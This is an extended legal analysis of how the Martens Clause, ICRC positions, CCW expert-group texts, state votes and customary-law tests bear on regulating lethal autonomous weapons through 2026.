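The preamble to the mine treaty cites public conscience to explain what moved governments to negotiate. It offers the call for a total ban as evidence of that conscience, and recognises the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines for their efforts. The cluster munitions treaty does the same and separately repeats the Martens Clause for cases the treaty doesn't cover, which would make little sense if the drafters thought the clause had already banned the weapon.

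The nuclear treaty comes closest to a legal claim, because it describes any use of the weapon as abhorrent by the Martens Clause's own standards. The International Court of Justice was not willing to go that far in 1996. The United States, Britain and France responded to the treaty by rejecting any suggestion that it reflected customary law or helped to develop it. They were trying to prevent the conscience of the majority from binding the minority, which is the result a supporter of the broad reading would want.

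In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to withdraw from the mine treaty so that they could use mines in their own defence. Withdrawing would have gained them nothing if public conscience had outlawed mines independently of the treaty, so they evidently believed that the treaty, not public conscience, bound them. By May 2026 Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), was offering campaigners strategies for "challenging times".

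Conscience seems to affect states that have not joined a treaty, at least for a while. The United States stayed out of the mine treaty but hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War. It also followed its 1995 policy on lasers for years before accepting Protocol IV in 2009. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma helps to explain why nobody, including states outside the protocol, has produced or used blinding lasers in war. Stigma may well have helped, but Lodal's remark suggests that a lack of military interest would explain much of the same restraint.

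The record is also more mixed than Human Rights Watch implies. Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder during the 1991 Gulf War. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, though an ordinary military laser can cause the same injury. North Korea, which has never joined the CCW, reportedly aimed a Chinese-made blinding laser at two American helicopters in 2003 without hurting anyone.

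Campaigners who want to ban a weapon also have to choose where to negotiate. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* recounts how opponents of mines and of cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt there and won broad bans without the largest military powers. Opponents of blinding lasers stayed and accepted a narrow text with several gaps, but China, Russia and eventually the United States agreed to be bound by it.

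## How the ICRC has used the clause

In May 1995, five months before states banned blinding lasers, the ICRC called deliberate blinding illegal under existing law. It has never said the same of autonomous weapons as a class, and asks for a treaty instead. Over the past decade it has mentioned the Martens Clause less and less, even though others' arguments about the clause often start from the ICRC's commentaries.

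### What the ICRC thinks the clause means

Governments have twice given the clause a larger place than the ICRC had proposed. The withdrawal article in the ICRC's 1948 draft of the Geneva Conventions contained nothing like the clause. A Red Cross conference in Stockholm added a sentence on a departing state's other legal obligations, and in 1949 a delegation suggested replacing that sentence with one modelled on the clause. The ICRC's 1973 draft of Protocol I included the clause only in the preamble, and governments moved it into Article 1.

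The ICRC set out its view of Protocol I in the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987). According to the commentary, the clause rules out the idea that whatever treaties don't prohibit is permitted, and it keeps the underlying principles in force whatever new technology appears. Both points help against a government that treats silence as permission, but neither gives a court a test for when a weapon offends humanity. Ticehurst cites the commentary for his intermediate reading of the clause.

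The ICRC regards the clause as customary law but left it out of its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, which listed 161 rules. As Paulina Rob recalls in Articles of War, the ICRC explained that the clause was not "developed in sufficient detail for inclusion".

The ICRC's *Article 62* (2017), a newer commentary on the withdrawal article of the Second Geneva Convention, is just as cautious. The ICRC repeats the two points from 1987 and adds that the clause is, at a minimum, a reminder that custom still applies. It attributes every wider idea to others: that humanity and conscience have legal force of their own, that they reduce the state practice needed for custom, and that they guide interpretation. So in 2017 the ICRC had not adopted even the last of these, which is the middle reading.

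Other ICRC texts go further. The ICRC's teaching casebook describes the conduct of warring parties as "regulated at a minimum" by the law of nations, the laws of humanity and public conscience, which is compatible with the broad reading. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews calls for testing new weapons against the clause. Rob also thinks that an ICRC paper on cyber operations could imply one of the broader readings. The ICRC has no single settled reading of the clause, though the 2017 commentary is its most careful discussion.

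### From a moral question to a treaty proposal

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011 and began asking states to set limits on them in 2015. At its August 2017 round table, which led to its 2018 ethics report, the ICRC asked whether humanity and public conscience could allow machines to make life-and-death decisions.

The ICRC took the question to governments that November, at the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts. Its statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asked them to work out how much human control a weapon needs to comply with international law and to be acceptable under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Listing the two requirements separately implies that a weapon could be lawful and still unacceptable. The ICRC said that humanity and conscience "provide moral guidance" and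 support its call for limits. It described the state of the public conscience as "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons beyond human control. That fits the polls fairly well, but discomfort is much weaker than the "dictates" the clause refers to.

At that stage the ICRC had not decided whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. It decided in May 2021, when the ICRC (2021) published a position and a background paper calling for new legally binding rules. It made three recommendations:

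- Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- Prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
- Restrict all the others by type of target, by duration, area and scale of use, and by situation, for example to places without civilians, and require effective human supervision.

Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented these to diplomats in a speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He said new rules were needed to clarify how existing law constrains the weapons and to supplement that law, including on ethical grounds. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed this as a clear determination that new rules are needed.

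The ICRC's 2021 papers refer to the principles of humanity but never to the clause or to public conscience. They still include evidence of public conscience, citing the concerns of states, scientists, philosophers, human rights specialists and "the public at large" to support its recommended ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch had offered much the same evidence in 2018 to argue that the weapons contravene the clause. The ICRC uses it to recommend a rule, so it doesn't have to prove that the concern amounts to a dictate of public conscience.

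The ICRC also answered the argument that machines might follow the law better than soldiers do. It thinks the right comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen, because people use both autonomous and other weapons. That is a useful correction. But the ICRC went on to claim that autonomous weapons "actually weaken precision and accuracy", which confuses knowing which target will be hit with hitting the right kind of target. A commander may know less about which tank the weapon will hit, while the weapon hits tanks, and only tanks, more reliably than a tired crew. Testing is needed to find out whether autonomous weapons are that reliable.

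### What the law already forbids and what needs a new rule

The ICRC published its fullest legal analysis in October 2025, revised it in December and posted the revision in March 2026. The paper excludes the Martens Clause from its scope, along with ethics, accountability, human rights law and the risk of proliferation. A footnote cites the clause as it appears in the withdrawal articles of the Geneva Conventions, which bind practically every state, rather than in Protocol I. The clause's language appears elsewhere only in passing, in the executive summary added in the revision.

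The ICRC's analysis starts from ordinary targeting rules, which place duties on people, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what will trigger it, when or where. In the ICRC's view, that person must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Nobody can do this unless the area, the time and the kinds of target are tightly limited.

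The argument relies on the claim that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC admits that lawyers disagree about this. It cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

**Unpredictable weapons.** Customary law already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC argues that using a weapon when its users cannot predict or explain what will set it off is "tantamount to blind firing". It has in mind weapons whose machine-learning software keeps changing after launch, and swarms whose collective behaviour users can predict only as probabilities. A treaty ban would mostly spell out which weapons the existing prohibition covers.

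**Weapons that target people.** Here the ICRC's legal argument is that a target profile, the stored description that a weapon matches against its sensor data, can't capture who is protected:

- A civilian who steals arms from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target while he does it. One who steals them to sell is not.
- Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender. Others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk.
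- A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look, in sensor data, much like one about to shoulder a weapon.

Many such weapons used together could also break the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. That risk is a good reason for a precautionary ban, but it doesn't make every such weapon illegal already. The ICRC therefore also relies on ethics, calling the ban necessary both because of the legal risk and because it considers the weapons ethically unacceptable.

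The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that target objects to be limited to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel is a lawful target only while troops are staying in it, and a weapon's target profile can't easily track that. A weapon set to recognise a submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one set to recognise a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed may well attack the same model full of fleeing civilians.

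The table separates what the ICRC derives from existing law from what each rule would add to it.

| Recommended rule | Existing law, as the ICRC sees it | What the rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Weapons and attacks must not be indiscriminate | Certainty about which weapons this excludes |
| No weapons that target people | Civilians, the wounded and those surrendering are protected | A ban even where a particular use might be lawful |
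| Only targets that are military by nature | Each target must be a military objective at the time of the strike | A ban on striking targets that are lawful only because of their use, purpose or location |
| Only where no civilians are present | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive | A ban on some attacks that proportionality allows |
| Supervision, with the ability to intervene | Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | An explicit duty to build this ability in, or a self-destruct mechanism where it isn't feasible |

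The ICRC thinks a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of these limits. It wants a treaty partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require. That is a fair reason, but the limits in the middle rows of the table would do more than clarify those rules, because an army that accepted them would give up some attacks it may lawfully make today.

### The wording of August 2026

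The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) responded to a draft report, circulated by the Group's chair in July, that set out possible elements of a treaty. The ICRC called these elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It also objected that they did not ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons and that they dropped the limit, found in earlier drafts, to targets that are military by nature.

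The first of two provisions the ICRC proposed would prohibit states from developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The part about target profiles would cover a drone that searches for a face, the outline of a body or body heat.

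This wording restricts weapons by their target profile, not by who dies. A weapon that looks for tanks would be allowed, subject to the other limits, even though tanks have crews. This makes the rule much easier to apply, since an inspector can ask what a weapon is built to recognise.

The ICRC also gave reasons that apply beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire the weapons, and human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

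The ICRC backed the proposal with political pressure. In 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026. Their renewed appeal, on 25 August 2026, asked only that the CCW's review conference in November decide to start negotiating. The conference agreed to begin work on rules but left open whether they would be binding. The renewed appeal said that future generations would ask whether leaders had acted "when there was still a chance to set limits". This is an appeal to conscience in the ordinary sense, addressed to governments as lawmakers.

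### Is this the middle reading?

The ICRC describes its extra prohibitions as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", and says it proposed them so that the text would not only restate the law. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Martens Clause already outlaws anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The ICRC can treat the clause as a reason to legislate without adopting the middle reading, which concerns how to interpret existing rules. Even Greenwood, who reads the clause narrowly, accepts it as a reason to legislate.

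The ICRC comes close to the middle reading when it interprets the duty of precaution. It argues that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy that duty. It also argues that an army can't excuse the lack of a warning or a last check by saying that its weapon is too fast, if another weapon would have made these steps feasible. Both are interpretations of loosely worded rules in favour of the potential victims, and a court that applied the clause might well reach them. But the ICRC bases them on the wording and purpose of the rules and does not rely on the clause.

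I think the ICRC therefore reaches some of the same results as the middle reading through ordinary interpretation, and uses humanity and conscience to argue for new law.

The omission of the clause is probably deliberate, because opponents in the CCW, such as the United States, would have an easy reason to reject a proposal that depended on it.

### The legal weight of ICRC views

The ICRC can't make law. It isn't a party to the treaties, and Maurer acknowledged in 2021 that it is up to states to decide whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that the conduct of bodies like the ICRC does not count as practice that forms customary law, though it may influence what states do.

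The ICRC's commentaries have roughly the standing of expert scholarship, which the International Court of Justice may use as a subsidiary means of determining the law. The ICRC describes a commentary as a tool for scholars and practitioners. The 1987 commentary carries some extra weight because most of its authors attended the conference that adopted the Protocols. But they were there as ICRC delegates, so their account of a disputed clause is not evidence of what governments agreed.

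Readers of the ICRC's 2025 paper need to distinguish its interpretations of existing law from its proposals. A court could adopt the ICRC's explanation of what the duty of precaution requires as a correct statement of existing law, but the ban it recommends on anti-personnel autonomous weapons binds nobody until states accept it. The paper makes this distinction harder to follow than it should be, because nearly every passage of legal analysis ends in a recommendation.

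ICRC statements might also count as evidence of the public conscience. The 2017 commentary mentions a suggestion that one can identify the public conscience in the motives of the states, organisations and individuals behind humanitarian treaties. On that view the joint appeals would be evidence, but only weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, since they come from advocates of the rule in question.

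### Too far, or not far enough

Some military lawyers have long thought that the ICRC presents its wishes as law. In *Commentary*, a reply to the American critics John Murphy and Hays Parks, Sandoz defended Protocol I and the 1987 commentary but granted that both were far from perfect. He added that nobody can simply say that the Protocols are or are not customary law.

The 2025 paper's case against states outside Protocol I depends on customary law. For this, the ICRC relies heavily on its own 2005 study. Rob quotes the study's introduction as accepting that a rule may exist when it is "a desirable one" and there is no important legal opinion against it. A government that rejects this method can also reject some of the paper's premises.

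Critics can also object to the ICRC's claim that the ban on targeting people is "grounded in present practice". In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. In 2025 it repeated the argument, but it also warned of a trend towards offensive weapons and cited a UN panel's report that drones may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya without an operator in 2020. If armies start to use such weapons openly, present practice will become an argument against the ban.

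The opposite complaint is that the ICRC neglects the clause, despite having done so much to explain it. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons could undermine humanity and public conscience, but its main legal paper does not explain what either means in law. Its ethical objection then has no legal basis, and a government can accept all of the targeting analysis, promise to follow existing law and still reject the ban.

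This second complaint seems stronger for anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC argues only that there is a significant risk of violations, and the middle reading would resolve that kind of doubt in favour of the people at risk. The ICRC could have argued that a weapon unable to recognise surrender is unlawful wherever the enemy might surrender, because the clause requires that interpretation of Article 41. It would have had to defend a reading of the clause that its own commentary only attributes to others, but the judges in *Kupreškić* had already defended that reading. This would also have given states that want a ban an argument under existing law while they wait for a treaty.

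## What states have said and done about autonomous weapons

The ICRC can only propose rules, but states can create customary law through their conduct. If most states already treated a ban on autonomous weapons as law, the dispute over how to read the Martens Clause would matter much less, because even the narrow reading preserves customary law. States have discussed the weapons under the CCW since 2014 and voted on them in the UN General Assembly every year since 2023, and some have been buying and using them throughout.

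### The test for custom

In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that helps to codify and develop international law, issued sixteen conclusions that set out the usual test for identifying customary law. They aren't binding, but they are a good short statement of how courts and governments approach the question.

A customary rule needs both general practice and *opinio juris*, and a lawyer has to establish each separately. Practice includes military conduct in the field, legislation, diplomatic statements and votes in international organisations. Deliberately refraining from an action also counts. Practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not last for any particular time. If a government says one thing and does another, its practice may carry less weight.

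Military manuals, legal opinions and public statements can show *opinio juris*, but a policy that a government feels free to drop does not. A government's silence can also show it, if that government had both the chance and a reason to protest another government's conduct. A General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may be evidence of one, depending on its wording and who voted for it.

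Lawyers disagree about whose conduct matters most. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice wrote that the practice should include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". The United States used a version of this argument to defend nuclear weapons. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that the states most involved in an activity must be considered, but adds that the phrase does not refer to a state's power. The specially affected states should therefore include both those that build autonomous weapons and those whose people are struck by them, and Ukraine belongs to both groups.

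A persistent objector is exempt from a rule only if it objected clearly and openly while the rule was forming. The exception doesn't apply to the few norms that no state may opt out of, such as the prohibition of genocide, but a ban on autonomous weapons is far from having that status.

### Principles, votes and head counts

The CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. They affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to machines. They also affirmed that a state developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. These points restate existing law or follow closely from it, which is probably why every party could accept them. But the states also said that "relevant ethical perspectives"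 should guide their further work.

In 2025, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution reaffirming that a weapon "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used", and applying this expressly to autonomous weapons. This rule covers every weapon, so even a government that reads the Martens Clause narrowly can vote for it. The resolution also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

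On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a new text. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

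The committee voted 163 to five to ask the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. A state can vote for negotiations without claiming that the law already forbids anything, and "an instrument" may turn out to be a set of voluntary guidelines. Løvold also cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support for controls in opinion polls likewise doesn't show that people think the weapons are unlawful now.

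In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states supported the draft text then under discussion. The group included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. By August 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties, as ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the figure at 76 in early September. That includes 70 parties, a majority of the CCW's 128.

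Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (November 2026) gives the highest figure. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 states more weakly, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The earlier tallies count states ready to negotiate, while the last includes states merely open to doing so, so the figures don't form a single trend. They do show that most CCW parties want a treaty. In Cryer's terms, that is mainly evidence that states feel a need for law, whereas the test requires a belief that the law already exists.

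### The Martens Clause in the experts' text

The text that the Group of Governmental Experts negotiated from 2024 to 2026 is more telling evidence, because governments had to agree on each phrase. The group's mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round.

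The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records the Group's provisional consensus on formulations arranged in five boxes, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is. The first four of Box II's five statements about existing law are that parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons, that humanitarian law governs past, present and future weapons, that it places duties on people and not on machines, and that it applies fully to autonomous weapons.

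The fifth is the Martens Clause. In cases that the CCW, its protocols and other agreements do not cover, "the civilian population and the combatants at all times remain under the protection" of principles derived from custom, humanity and public conscience. The wording comes from the CCW's preamble but omits "shall", which some delegations resisted elsewhere because it sounded like treaty language.

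The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, officially, but the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report very probably keeps the clause, as paragraph 30.

The numbering is the main reason to think so. The chair built the substantive part of the report from the rolling text. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July draft defined the weapons in paragraph 25 and began its prohibitions at paragraph 31. That leaves paragraphs 26 to 30 for the five statements of box II, the last of which was the clause.

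The later changes are also consistent with this. The chair went through the main ones on 3 September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had cut the reference to technology from paragraph 27, which matches the second statement in the box, and removed the old paragraph 34 on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. He mentioned no change to paragraph 30. On the last day, Türkiye still referred to paragraph 25 as the definition and to paragraph 31 as a provision containing "must". Human Rights Watch lists what the final text lost and doesn't mention the Martens Clause.

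### What the experts dropped

Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on late changes to provisions that had wide support. The adopted text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

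Some of these cuts had reasonable grounds. The British delegation pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, though it was willing to keep explainability. Ukraine had argued earlier in the same meeting that requiring predictability was common sense, because anyone responsible for a weapon would want it to be predictable. The chair's summary of the final text mentions a weaker requirement, that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

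Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law, but the change may be slightly smaller. The chair describes the remaining phrase as international law "applicable in armed conflict", which India had recommended because it comes from the CCW's preamble. Russia wanted a reference to humanitarian law alone, and Brazil wanted the wider reference because humanitarian law is not the only law that applies in war. The compromise leaves some room for the human rights law argument that Shany and Shereshevsky prefer to the Martens Clause.

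The most interesting change for the Martens Clause is the removal of a reference to ethics. The December text had asked states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when they assess a weapon's effects. India, which is not an opponent of military technology, supported keeping the phrase. A paragraph invoking the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience stayed, apparently without dispute.

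Governments may have left the clause unchallenged because every party had already accepted it by joining the CCW, which would have made objecting awkward. But their silence also suggests that the governments that disliked the reference to ethics did not expect the clause to restrict them. A government that believed the clause could outlaw its weapons would surely have fought harder over paragraph 30 than over a passing mention of ethics. This is indirect evidence for a modest reading of the clause.

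### Human control, and what Türkiye put on record

The parties affirmed by consensus that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. This part of the text is the most likely to reflect a shared legal belief, and the delegations argued over it phrase by phrase.

The December version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the summer the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement", and several delegations thought the change mattered. Austria argued that a person has to judge a situation before deciding what control it needs. It rejected any wording that would make a single authorisation before launch sufficient, but accepted that direct control need not be constant. Ireland, supported by Brazil and Peru, proposed wording under which control would "give effect to" the human judgement. India saw the listed measures, such as limits on area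 and duration, as ways to support compliance, not as requirements.

Before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye put its own understanding on record, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed:

- The set of elements creates no new legal obligations and doesn't alter existing ones.
- Where the text uses "must", it reflects only the obligations that each state already has, which for Türkiye don't include those of Additional Protocol I.
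- By accepting these formulations, Türkiye does not acknowledge them as settled customary law.
- The references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant direct control.
- The Group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

Türkiye's statement very clearly denies *opinio juris*, and no later court could treat its vote for the report as an admission that the contents were already law. Türkiye is only one state, but it is a major producer of armed drones. Although the statement's list of "must" paragraphs was expressly not exhaustive, it didn't include paragraph 30, so the statement does not directly dispute the Martens Clause.

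Governments that wanted more from the text also did not treat it as law. France reminded the Group that the text was not a treaty and that nobody had a mandate to negotiate one. Portugal argued for flexibility on the grounds that the delegations were neither codifying nor developing international law. This argument helped to produce consensus, but it also limits what that consensus can prove.

Ukraine was the main exception among the delegations that spoke on these points. It described the review of new weapons as an emerging standard of international law, whether or not a state has joined Protocol I, and the duty to suppress and investigate violations as a customary norm. Such statements count as evidence of custom, but these concern reviews and investigations, not a prohibition of any weapon.

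### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The Group recommended that the conference endorse its set of elements and decide by consensus on further work. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Austria answered that another mandate merely to talk would solve nothing.

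Løvold describes two proposals for a negotiating mandate. In October, a group of seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The word "protocol" mattered because CCW protocols are treaties, which bind the states that join them.

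The conference kept the two-year schedule but dropped the commitment to a binding instrument. According to Jurist, it gave the Group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law governs the weapons. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the governments that wanted a binding mandate could not outvote the two countries.

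The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the conference's result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Stop Killer Robots had described a mandate with no specified outcome as a "meaningless waste of resources that states should reject" before the conference, and afterwards it criticised the adopted mandate as diluted. Both views have some merit. States have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but the most powerful opponents have kept their veto over what it will be, and the CCW has not produced a protocol since 2003.

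The outcome is mostly evidence against a customary rule. If states can't agree that their future text should bind anyone, it's difficult to argue that they think its contents already bind them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a state can refuse a treaty without denying a customary rule, and Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient even presupposes that there is law to apply.

### Use and procurement

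Conduct on the battlefield also counts as practice, but assessing it requires deciding which weapons are autonomous. The chair recorded the Group's understanding that paragraph 25 applies according to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It does not cover a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets. Norway's examples during the debate were one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. If the operator has chosen only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the machine selects targets within it, the system is covered.

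Much of what journalists call autonomous warfare in Ukraine falls outside this definition. Typically a pilot picks out a vehicle on a video feed, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. She found that full autonomy was still a goal. This kind of guidance has spread quickly since. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits.

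Some reports describe weapons that choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of strikes on Russian equipment without a human operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself. These accounts come from a manufacturer and from an enemy's intelligence service, and outsiders can seldom check whether a person approved a particular strike. Human Rights Watch writes of "growing reports" of use, and *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a news agency report in The Express Tribune, treats the use of such weapons as established fact.

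States' responses to older weapons are firmer evidence. The Harpy, which selects the radar it attacks, has been in service since the 1990s, and Israel has sold it to China, India, South Korea and Türkiye. Ship-defence guns with automatic modes are older and far more common. Governments could have protested that these weapons were unlawful because no human chose the individual target, but they rarely did. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, such silence can count as acceptance.

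Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it presents this as policy and prohibits no category of weapon. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In December 2026 DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo about an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's drone programmes together and start work by October 2027. The name is weak evidence that the command's weapons would select their own targets, because American officials use "autonomous" for many systems that people still direct. Even so, the plan for a command suggests that the United States doesn't expect the law to forbid the technology.

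In the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that if a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within it, the defence confirms the rule. Armies that insist a person remained in control of their autonomous weapons therefore support a duty of human control, even when the claim is doubtful. If they start to argue that no person is needed, their practice will count against that duty.

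### Has conscience become custom?

The evidence gives different answers for different rules.

| Possible rule | What governments have said | What they have done | Is it custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons at all | Most want new rules, and few call every such weapon illegal | Bought and used some for decades, with little protest | No |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Many want a ban, but the experts' text has none | Few confirmed uses | No |
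| No weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law | Accepted by consensus | No government claims a right to use them | Yes, and it already was |
| Human judgement and control over attacks | Accepted by consensus, with the form left open | Users generally claim to keep it | Perhaps, with little content |

The second row matters most to opponents of the weapons, but the shortage of confirmed uses doesn't by itself show *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires restraint. Armies may have held back only because their software can't yet reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. Cassese's lower threshold for humanitarian custom wouldn't help either, since it relaxes the requirement of practice only when *opinio juris* is strong, and most governments have asked for a ban without claiming that one already exists.

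A duty of human control has better prospects. The United States, Russia, India and Türkiye have all accepted some version of it, including in a text they could have blocked. But they disagree about what it requires. Russia leaves the methods to each state, Türkiye denies that the wording adds anything to existing law, and the delegations could not settle whether approval before launch is enough. They roughly agree that a person must be able to judge, before or during an attack, whether it will be lawful. That would rule out releasing a weapon with no idea of what it will hit, which the ban on indiscriminate attacks already forbids.

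Even if a customary rule stricter than this minimum did form, the United States and Russia could probably claim to be exempt as persistent objectors, and the rule would then bind mainly the states that already wanted it. Both have openly opposed binding rules, although the American record is less consistent because of its votes in 2023 and 2024.

### What restating the clause can and cannot do

If paragraph 30 stands as expected, 128 states have affirmed by consensus that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons. No party could now repeat Russia's 1995 argument that modern treaties have made the clause redundant, or claim that it doesn't cover weapons controlled by software. The affirmation would also help a court that wanted to use humanity and public conscience to interpret an unclear targeting rule, though it would not oblige the court to do so.

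The parties could agree on the paragraph because it doesn't settle which reading of the clause is right. It also can't replace the missing ban on weapons that target people. If negotiators reject such a ban in 2027 or 2028, military lawyers may cite that as evidence that the weapons are lawful, as US Army lawyers did with blinding lasers in 1988.

The Martens Clause could gain legal weight if the Group's work ends in a binding protocol that includes the clause among its articles. States outside Protocol I, such as the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, have so far accepted the clause only in preambles and in the withdrawal articles of the Geneva Conventions. Any that joined the new protocol would be bound by the clause in the body of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

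A new treaty would also create a problem for the clause, which protects people in cases that treaties do not cover. Once a protocol regulates autonomous weapons in detail, a government could argue that it covers the whole subject and allows whatever it doesn't prohibit. A weak protocol might then leave less room for the clause than no protocol at all. Repeating the clause in the protocol would help guard against that argument, which may be the most practical reason to keep paragraph 30.

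## How far the clause reaches into AI development and AI that is not a weapon

The text that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 no longer mentions the design or development of autonomous weapons. The Martens Clause does not directly cover this work either, because it protects people in armed conflict and engineers do much of the work in peacetime. Training a targeting model in an office does not itself harm anyone the clause protects, even if an army later uses the model to do so.

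Development does come under one rule of humanitarian law, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts it among the few humanitarian rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. The Martens Clause can influence a weapon's design through that review if the reviewers consider it.

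### What Article 36 requires

The duty arises whenever a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. "Means" covers equipment, and "method" covers how an army uses it. The state has to check the weapon against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds it. Article 1(2) of the Protocol contains the clause, so reviewers can't dismiss it as a purely moral appeal.

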